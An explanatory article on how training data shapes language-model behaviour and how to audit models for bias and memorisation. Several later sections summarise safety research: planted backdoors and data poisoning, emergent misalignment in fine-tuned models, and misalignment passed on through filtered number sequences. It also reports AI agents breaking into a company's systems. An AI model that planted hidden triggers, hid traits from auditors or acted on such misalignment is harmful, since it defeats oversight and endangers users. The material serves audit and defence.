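# How training data shapes AI model behaviour, and how to audit a model for bias and memorisation

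## What training does to a model, and what an audit asks

A language model is a neural network that takes the opening words of a passage and computes how likely each possible next word is. A chatbot uses these probabilities to pick its answer one word at a time. Programmers write the code for this computation, but the probabilities come from training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its predictions fit a very large body of text, called the corpus. Image models learn in a similar way from pictures and their captions.

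*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet specific requirements. An audit for bias and memorisation examines what the model learned from its training data. Reviewing the code is not enough, because the code does not determine most of what the model will learn.

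### From random numbers to a trained model

A network's architecture is its design before training, including its layers, their size and the connections between them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives these dimensions for a family of six language models. The model labelled 7B reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has 36 layers, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. It has about nine billion weights, also known as parameters, which are the numbers adjusted in training. Developers often reuse an architecture. The K2-Horizon team took this model's depth, width and attention layout from Qwen3-8B, an earlier Alibaba model, and then trained the network on their own corpus.

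Before training, a model's weights are random. A random-number generator sets them from a starting number called the random seed, so two runs with the same seed and code begin with identical weights. The untrained network's predictions carry no information about any language.

Training repeats one short procedure many times. The software feeds a batch of text into the network, which computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary at every position. A formula called the loss scores these predictions against the token that comes next in the text. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, the loss at that position is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models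 with Attention* (2026) derives this expression from cross-entropy, a general measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, for the case where exactly one token counts as correct. Because the loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next in the corpus, it takes no account of whether the text is true, fair or copyrighted.

Developers train models in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one left. Pre-training is the longest. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained the largest base model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. It then mid-trained the model on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-answering, and used another 100 billion tokens to accustom it to long documents. The term mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining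 Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pre-training and longer than the fine-tuning that follows.

Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, defines as continued training on example conversations, with the loss computed only on the assistant's replies. The Olmo team then trained its model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more probable when an automatic check rewards it. These last two steps replace the next-token loss with other objectives. Since every stage has its own data, an unwanted behaviour may come from any of them.

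During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The K2-Horizon release includes 380 checkpoints for its six models. Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) does this by evaluating the earlier OLMo 2 models at every stage from pre-training to post-training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finished model is best understood as one snapshot of a process shaped by data, objective, architecture and optimisation.

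### Why a lower loss brings the model closer to its data

Suppose that a corpus contains the words "the nurse said" 100 times, and that the next word is "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "she" in this position, and 1 − p the probability of "he", leaving all other words aside. The average loss over the 100 cases is

L(p) = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

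The slope of this curve is −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = 0.9. The loss would be higher if the model gave "she" and "he" equal probabilities, or if it gave "she" a probability close to 1.

| Probability of "she" | Loss if the corpus has 90 "she", 10 "he" | Loss if the corpus has 10 "she", 90 "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
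| 0.99 | 0.47 | 4.15 |

The individual training steps lead to the same result. Each "she" raises the network's score for "she" by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each "he" lowers it by an amount proportional to p. At p = 0.5, ninety increases of 0.5 outweigh ten decreases of 0.5, so p rises. At p = 0.9, ninety increases of 0.1 cancel ten decreases of 0.9, and the score settles.

If the counts are reversed, so that "he" follows 90 times and "she" 10 times, the lowest loss moves to p = 0.1, even though the architecture, initialisation and loss formula are unchanged. Someone comparing the two models' code would find no difference, but would quickly see one after asking each model for a few dozen stories about a nurse.

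The same reasoning covers any context. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) defines the target for each context as the number of times a given token follows it, divided by the number of times the context occurs. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of these ratios, which measures how unpredictable the data are (0.33 in the nurse example). Any loss above that minimum measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's, and it is zero only when the two match. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states the result for language models in general, but warns that real training does not reach an exact match, because optimisation is imperfect, the data are finite, and the network's capacity is limited.

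Real networks' predictions do track word counts in their training data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the probabilities that more than 1,400 checkpoints gave to words in new sentences with simple statistics, including counts from the models' own training corpora. Three quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variation in those probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. The paper also reports that when three different architectures were trained on the same text in the same order, their log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. These networks were small, with at most 169 million weights, and were trained for only 4,000 steps. In the wider set of models, the predictions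 of larger models also moved further from the simplest word counts during training than those of smaller ones, so a large model is more than a frequency table.

A model also need not reproduce the frequencies in its training data proportionally. In a theoretical analysis of recommender systems that use the same type of network as language models, *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) finds that small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate exposure for items that are already popular. Biderman and colleagues say that a developer who wants an image generator to draw women in some profession at a chosen rate cannot achieve this by setting the same rate in the training data, and that they know of no training method that would. The nurse calculation gives the direction in which the data push the weights, but how far a particular model has moved has to be measured.

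### Bias and memorisation

The same training loss produces both bias and memorisation. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people or other entities. Memorisation means that the model's weights encode a specific training text. Its sign is that the model assigns the text a higher probability than the text's ordinary predictability can explain.

In the nurse example, the bias comes from a pattern across many texts, not from any single sentence. Deleting one of the 90 sentences with "she" moves the best value of p only from 0.900 to 0.899. By contrast, when a run of fifty words occurs in only one text, the ratio of counts for the next token is one out of one, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 1. The same holds for every later token in the text. Deleting the text removes these targets. A model that reached the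 minimum everywhere would recite its whole corpus. Real models do not come near that, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that word-for-word memorisation mostly takes considerable repetition of the text in training.

Bias matters because it can lead to unequal treatment. The cases Biderman and colleagues collect include face-recognition systems whose error rates differ dramatically between demographic groups, and tools that more often wrongly predict reoffending for people from minoritised racial groups. They also include DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words like "Black" or "female" to prompts without telling users, which changed the pictures but left the learned association in the model's weights.

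Memorisation can expose personal data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from web text. They then gave Pythia models, which are open to researchers along with their training data, the words that preceded each item in its original document. The model with 6.9 billion weights completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest model tested, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7%.

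It also raises the question of whether a model contains copies of the works in its corpus. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that it can, in a case about nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), the court counted both the lyrics memorised in the weights and those in the answers as reproductions. The judges did not know the specific training data, but comparing the lyrics with answers to simple prompts was enough to convince them. The same court reached a similar finding against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The law is still unsettled, even where the technical facts are fairly clear. The ruling against OpenAI is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and the Suno judgment is not yet final, according to CMS's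 *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The Suno decision also contradicts an English one in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, as the British journalists' newsletter The Freelance points out in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

### What an auditor may receive

Casper and colleagues sort access to a model into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities, and white-box access gives full access to the weights and computation. Outside-the-box access, in their terms, covers documentation, code, training data and the results of internal tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. It is more useful here to go through the items one by one.

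| Item | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare how the model treats different groups; try to draw out training text |
| Code | Establish the architecture and the training procedure, though not what the model learned |
| Final weights | Compute the probability of any text, examine the network's internal activity, train the model further |
| Checkpoints | Find the stage at which a behaviour appeared |
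| Training data | Search for texts, count patterns, and compare the counts with the model's behaviour |
| Training log | Follow the loss and settings through the run, and look for conflicts with the developer's account |

"Training data" can mean either the pool of available text or the mix a model is trained on. Ettinger and colleagues publish both a pool of nine trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of roughly six trillion that they drew from it for pre-training, in which some documents may appear more than once. The loss depends on the mix, so an auditor who counted "the nurse said she" in the pool could get the wrong ratio. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists evidence other than training data, including records of computing use and approval emails.

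Few auditors get most of this. Outside researchers often have to work from outputs, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes, while a company's internal teams may see the whole training pipeline. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent security investigation. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the only external inquiry consisted of three researchers working for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved. Open-data models, which developers release with their training data, are the exception, which is why much of the evidence about training data comes from Pythia, OLMo and a few others.

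How much access an auditor needs depends on what they want to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and tested how well an auditor could estimate the gap in each one's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger network for analysing the answers improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's internals. This is encouraging for outsiders who want to measure a bias, but queries of this kind cannot identify the training texts behind it, however many the auditor makes.

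### The audit's questions

What does the model do? An auditor answers with tests of its outputs or probabilities, such as how often "she" follows "the nurse said".

A model's behaviour alone rarely shows which data caused it. In November 2026, Radar Digital reported in *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* that the two chatbots had been giving a Spanish engineer's private number to people looking for pharmacies and shops. The chatbots could have memorised the number from training text, taken it from a faulty web page they looked up at the time, or invented digits that happened to match it.

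An audit needs to check whether training used the data that the developer disclosed, even when the developer has released a lot. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compared the digital fingerprints of the OLMo 2 files and found that the main version of the 13B base model matched two checkpoints, one labelled as pre-training and the other as mid-training. Mid-training changes the weights, so at least one of those labels is almost certainly wrong.

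## What inspecting an untrained architecture can and cannot show

An auditor who has a model's code but neither its weights nor its training data cannot tell which function the model computes. The formula y = wx is a simple example. It doubles its input if w = 2 and reverses the sign if w = −1, but the formula alone doesn't show the value of w. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) likewise describe a neural network's architecture as defining a class of functions, from which each setting of the weights picks one.

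Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when results on training data carry over to new data, can give some assurance about every function in a class if the class is narrow enough. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain its central theorem: if the class has limited flexibility to fit arbitrary data and the training sample is large enough, a model's error on the sample will probably be close to its error on new cases from the same source. A well-known experiment showed that ordinary image networks are far too flexible for this guarantee to be useful.

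### The same networks with true and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every label with a randomly chosen class and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Since the new labels had no connection with the pictures, a network could fit them only by memorising which label went with which picture. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

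| Network and data | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

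Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so one of the two small Inception models is no better than chance on new photographs, while the other is right about most of them. Both have the same architecture and training settings, so someone who reviewed only the code could not tell them apart, and both score perfectly on their training images.

These runs left out the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation, but with two of them switched on, Inception v3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. When the team randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks learned the pattern that remained and memorised the exceptions. They again fitted the whole training set, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

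Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. Their network reduces each example to a different number and orders the examples by that number. It has one unit per example. The first unit responds to every example, the second to all but the first, and so on. The first unit's weight can be chosen to get the first example right. The second unit has no effect on the first example, so its weight can then be chosen to correct the second, and so on. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, the network needs 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights, compared with about 1.65 million in the small Inception network. The proof covers only this purpose-built network, so the experiment is needed to test ordinary ones.

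The code also contains the training procedure, which narrows the possibilities further. Many settings of the weights fit the true labels perfectly but give different predictions for new pictures, and the procedure ends at one of them. Zhang and colleagues show that a linear model whose weights all start at zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers have proposed that deep networks similarly reach "simple" solutions, and that this is why they do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with its accuracy on new cases. Even in the linear case, small weights were a poor guide to accuracy. On a set of handwritten digits, an extra processing step halved the test error while the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

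### What the architecture settles

A reviewer can tell for certain from the architecture what types of input a model accepts and what types of output it produces. A classifier with 1,000 outputs cannot name a 1,001st class, and a model that accepts only text tokens cannot examine a photograph. The architecture may also set a maximum context length, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Text outside that window cannot affect the next prediction, but how well the model uses the text inside it depends on training.

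Biderman and colleagues note that developers can forecast a model's final pre-training loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and the computing budget, and use such forecasts to plan training runs. They add that researchers rarely predict how a model will behave before training it. The loss is an average over all the text, so two models can have the same loss while giving very different probabilities to "she" after "the nurse said".

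### How much a model can memorise

The number of weights limits how much training text a model can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random sequences. A model can predict such a sequence better than chance only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

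After training, the team computed the model's loss on the sequences in bits, which is −log₂ p for each token. If the loss on a sequence was 200 bits, the model had stored the other 504. As the training set grew, the total stored at first grew with it, then levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per weight for models with 16-bit weights. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8. The paper's overall estimate is about 3.6 bits, which for a model with 8 billion weights gives

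8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at 4 bytes per token, takes up 60 terabytes, or about 17,000 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the gap, because text is partly predictable and can be compressed. A token to which a good model gives a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to store, not 4 bytes (32 bits). Morris and colleagues put a corpus of 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, or just under 4 bits per token. Those 7 terabytes are still about 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity.

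The figure of 3.6 bits is less certain than the conclusion. It comes from models with at most about 20 million weights, and it depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with another family of small language models and found about 0.8 bits per weight. In both papers, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Both also note that they measured what the models stored during training, so the same architecture might be able to hold more. But a model cannot contain more information than the file holding its weights. 8 billion weights at 16 bits each occupy 16 gigabytes, and 7 terabytes is more than 400 times that.

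A model of this size cannot hold its whole corpus, but an auditor cannot tell from its total capacity which texts it holds. If a novel runs to 100,000 tokens and compresses to 4 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes has room for 72,000 novels. A developer may be right that the model is too small to contain all its training data, but the model could still contain a particular book or phone number.

### Bias that does not come from the training data

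Some researchers argue that architecture can be a source of bias. If so, inspecting it might reveal more than the random-label experiment suggests. The best evidence comes from face recognition. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 architectures on two collections of celebrity photographs, with men and women equally represented. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. Rank disparity, the difference between the average counts for men and women, is zero when the model does equally well on both.

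In 355 training runs by Dooley and colleagues, the disparity varied considerably between architectures, and accuracy predicted it poorly. Among the more accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. They then ran an automated search over 729 variants of one of the best networks. On the larger collection, the search produced a model with a disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.27 to 0.38 for three established architectures. They conclude that bias is inherent in architectures.

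This is good evidence that a developer can reduce a bias without changing the data. It is weaker evidence that the architecture was the sole cause, because the search also varied the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate. The team had to train and test the networks to find the disparities, because no one could have identified them from the code. The architectures with the best trade-offs also differed between the two collections. Changing the data could affect similar networks in opposite ways. When the researchers randomly changed some training labels for the group with the better accuracy, the disparity of one network from the search fell from 2.18 to 0.03, while that of a closely related network rose from 1.96 to 4.50.

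Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, tested untrained face-recognition networks, whose weights were still random. On a test set balanced between men and women, the networks matched men's photographs more accurately than women's. Training data cannot have caused that gap, and the team left the cause open. The test photographs may have caused it, since even a random network turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. That would favour any group whose members each look more alike across their own photographs.

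Training then changed the accuracy gap between men and women substantially. Cherepanova and colleagues varied the share of men among the people in the training set from 0% to 100%. A higher share raised accuracy on men and lowered it on women, and the two were equal when about 10% of the people were men. A balanced training set therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, so the developer has to measure it. Language models seem to start out differently, because the link between corpus and bias is absent at initialisation.

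Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues more generally that design choices can affect accuracy for under-represented groups. Her examples are the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training example can influence the model. She also doubts that developers can solve the problem through the data alone. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, they would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm, and to have complete and reliable labels for them. They rarely have either, and even when they have both, a model may still rely on other features that correlate with those attributes.

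Hooker is right that an audit limited to the data would miss some causes of bias. But the choices she names matter most for groups with few training examples, and a reviewer cannot identify those groups from the code.

### What a code review can find

Reviewing the code is still worthwhile because it can reveal some faults. Cherepanova and colleagues traced one such fault to a common sampling method that shows the network every person equally often, regardless of how many photographs there are of each. With this method, accuracy on men or women could fall once photographs of that group made up more than 60% of the training set. Networks trained without it were less affected by the imbalance. A reviewer could spot the sampling method in a few minutes and ask how many photographs there were of each person.

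A more serious fault may be deliberate. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that an attacker can design a model's structure to contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. According to the paper, such a backdoor can survive retraining on clean data, and current inspection methods cannot reliably rule one out.

A fault found in the architecture is a definite finding, but a reviewer who finds none cannot certify that the trained model is free of bias or memorised text, because most possible faults would be in the weights learned during training.

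### What code and data together leave to chance

Even the training data and code together would not fully show how a trained model will behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in random seed. On standard ImageNet photographs, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

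The same happened with gender bias in BERT, an early language model from Google. The team pre-trained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. For a range of occupations, they then checked whether each of the 100 resulting models rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each US occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The models' scores on the ordinary similarity test hardly varied and did little to predict which models were more biased.

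All 100 correlations were positive, so the seed affected the strength of the association but not its direction. The variation was still large enough to mislead anyone comparing architectures. On a separate test of stereotypes, the scores of the five pre-trained copies were further apart than those of the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

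D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result from such a test describes an individual checkpoint, and that claims about an architecture require tests of several seeds. For an auditor, this means testing the weights the developer has released or plans to release. If the developer retrains the model with a new seed, the earlier results may no longer hold, even if the code and data are unchanged.

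## Experiments that change the data and watch the behaviour change

To find out what a set of training texts does to a model, researchers can train two models that differ only in those texts and compare them. The random-label experiment on image classifiers used this method, called counterfactual retraining. Several teams have since used it to study what language models know and how they behave. Others use it to study social bias by changing the data recipe, or to study memorisation by inserting chosen texts. The choice of comparison model matters because any further training can change a model, whatever the new texts contain.

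### Removing a subject from pre-training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering a subject out of the training data keeps a model from learning it. The subject was biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject, then discarded every document containing two or more of those terms. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on the rest and compared it with one of the same architecture trained on the unfiltered text. They trained both models on 550 billion tokens, repeating a small part of the filtered data to reach that total.

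| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, four answers shown together | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Removed subject, each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a standard test) | 44.92% | 43.21% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests, and the filtered model did no better when it had to score each answer without seeing the others. When it could see all four answers, it still scored ten points above chance, which may partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test. The team had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. An auditor who used the original questions might have mistaken such tricks for knowledge and decided that the filter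 had failed.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Fine-tuning had usually undone earlier safeguards, the kind developers add after pre-training, within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not many, and that someone able to run 100 could cheaply run more. They think collecting good data on the subject would be the greater obstacle.

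The most useful comparison for an auditor is with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a network's processing of a subject. Models with circuit breaking scored about as well as filtered ones on ordinary questions. The team then fine-tuned both kinds on general text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the removed subject did not change. An auditor who sees only outputs may therefore be unable to tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, but one with the weights can find out by training the model further.

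The filtered models could still use information in their prompts, and they answered well when the prompt included the abstract of a paper containing the answer. An auditor therefore still has to test any product that lets the model search the web, even if the developer has removed a subject from the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that come from a small share of the documents. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. A general tendency may not depend on any particular document and may be harder to remove.

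### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Web text includes many news stories, research papers and novels about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A chatbot trained to continue such text might behave like those systems when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The team compared four models with 6.9 billion weights. The baseline started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had pre-trained. For the second model, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pre-training data. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. AI systems facing a high-stakes choice took the harmful option in one model's synthetic documents and the acceptable option in the other's.

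The test consisted of 4,174 such choices, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the choices, and the team held back the remaining 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to them.

| Training data | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
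| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the baseline was already close to chance. Training on documents about harmful AI changed that rate by only six percentage points, and did not change it on the held-back questions. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour therefore comes mainly from the filtered model. The good examples had a much larger effect, which also appeared on the held-back questions. The team trained only one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so they could not measure how much the results would vary with the random seed.

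All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking for good conduct, the baseline still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about harmful AI now did better than the baseline, so an auditor who had found that text in the corpus and predicted a worse chatbot would have been wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct.

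The timing of the documents also mattered. In another run, the team added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model given more than ten times as many of these tokens throughout base-model training. An auditor who only counts documents across the whole corpus would miss the effect of timing, and should also check when in training the documents appeared.

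### A narrow dataset with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, each consisting of code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. It wrote, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

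Two control datasets did not have a similar effect. One had secure code, and the other had the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intent implied by the assistant's answers. A search that counted insecure programs would find the same number in the harmful dataset and the educational one, so an auditor has to read each answer together with its request.

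Later work has reproduced the effect with other data and models. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up studies in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations led to misalignment rates of up to 40%, in models with as few as half a billion weights. They also found the effect in a base model that had not gone through post-training. Training on incorrect answers written by people misaligned models too, but many of the misaligned responses were also incoherent.

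One follow-up study, however, mixed insecure code with harmless examples and found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the data was insecure. A small amount of further training on harmless examples also reduced the effect considerably.

The effect is easy to miss because it depends on how the auditor asks. When Betley and colleagues told models to format their answers as Python code, misaligned answers became more common and appeared in some models that had seemed unaffected. An auditor should therefore ask some general questions in the format of the fine-tuning data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment varied between questions, and that the network's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

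### How few documents it takes

Despite the 75% threshold, an auditor cannot always safely ignore a small amount of bad data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

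The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

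The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

If the other documents were as long on average as the planted ones, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be planted. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a planted one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1.9 million, and they would still have to distinguish a planted page ending in gibberish from ordinary web junk. In the pre-training text of the largest Olmo 3 model, the 420,000 planted tokens would make up one in 13 million, though no one has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

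The nurse example suggests why the share of planted documents matters so little here. If the trigger phrase appears only in those documents, gibberish follows it every time, however much other text there is. But harmless code answers the same kinds of request as insecure code, so adding more of it makes the model less likely to predict insecure code. An auditor should therefore be wary of any rule that ignores data below a certain percentage, and should search the whole corpus where possible. Ordinary tests of the finished model are unlikely to help because they will not contain the trigger.

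Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They also note that more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A thorough search can find a planted document if the auditor knows what to look for, but there was nothing recognisable to find in an experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026). *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* examines distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Developers use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models.

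Researchers gave one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, discarded any output that contained anything else, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the results. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt caused no comparable shift. The researchers call the effect subliminal learning.

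Misalignment spread in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiment and had it write number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. A student trained on the misaligned teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though the team had kept only correct solutions that another model classified as harmless.

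Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits. They read the most frequent outputs themselves and had a language model classify the data, but it did no better than chance. They also put the number sequences into a model's prompt instead of training it on them, and its preferences did not change.

#### Why the starting point matters

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its score for owls is a, its score for a certain number is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to favour owls raises a to 0.2, which also raises its number score to 0.2. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. This raises each of its weights to 0.1, so its owl score rises to 0.1 without any training on owls.

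Now suppose the student starts with a = 0.5 and b = 0. Its number score is 0.5, so training lowers each weight by 0.15 to match the teacher's 0.2. Its owl score falls to 0.35. The two models' number scores differed mainly because the models started from different weights, so matching the scores did not pass on the preference for owls.

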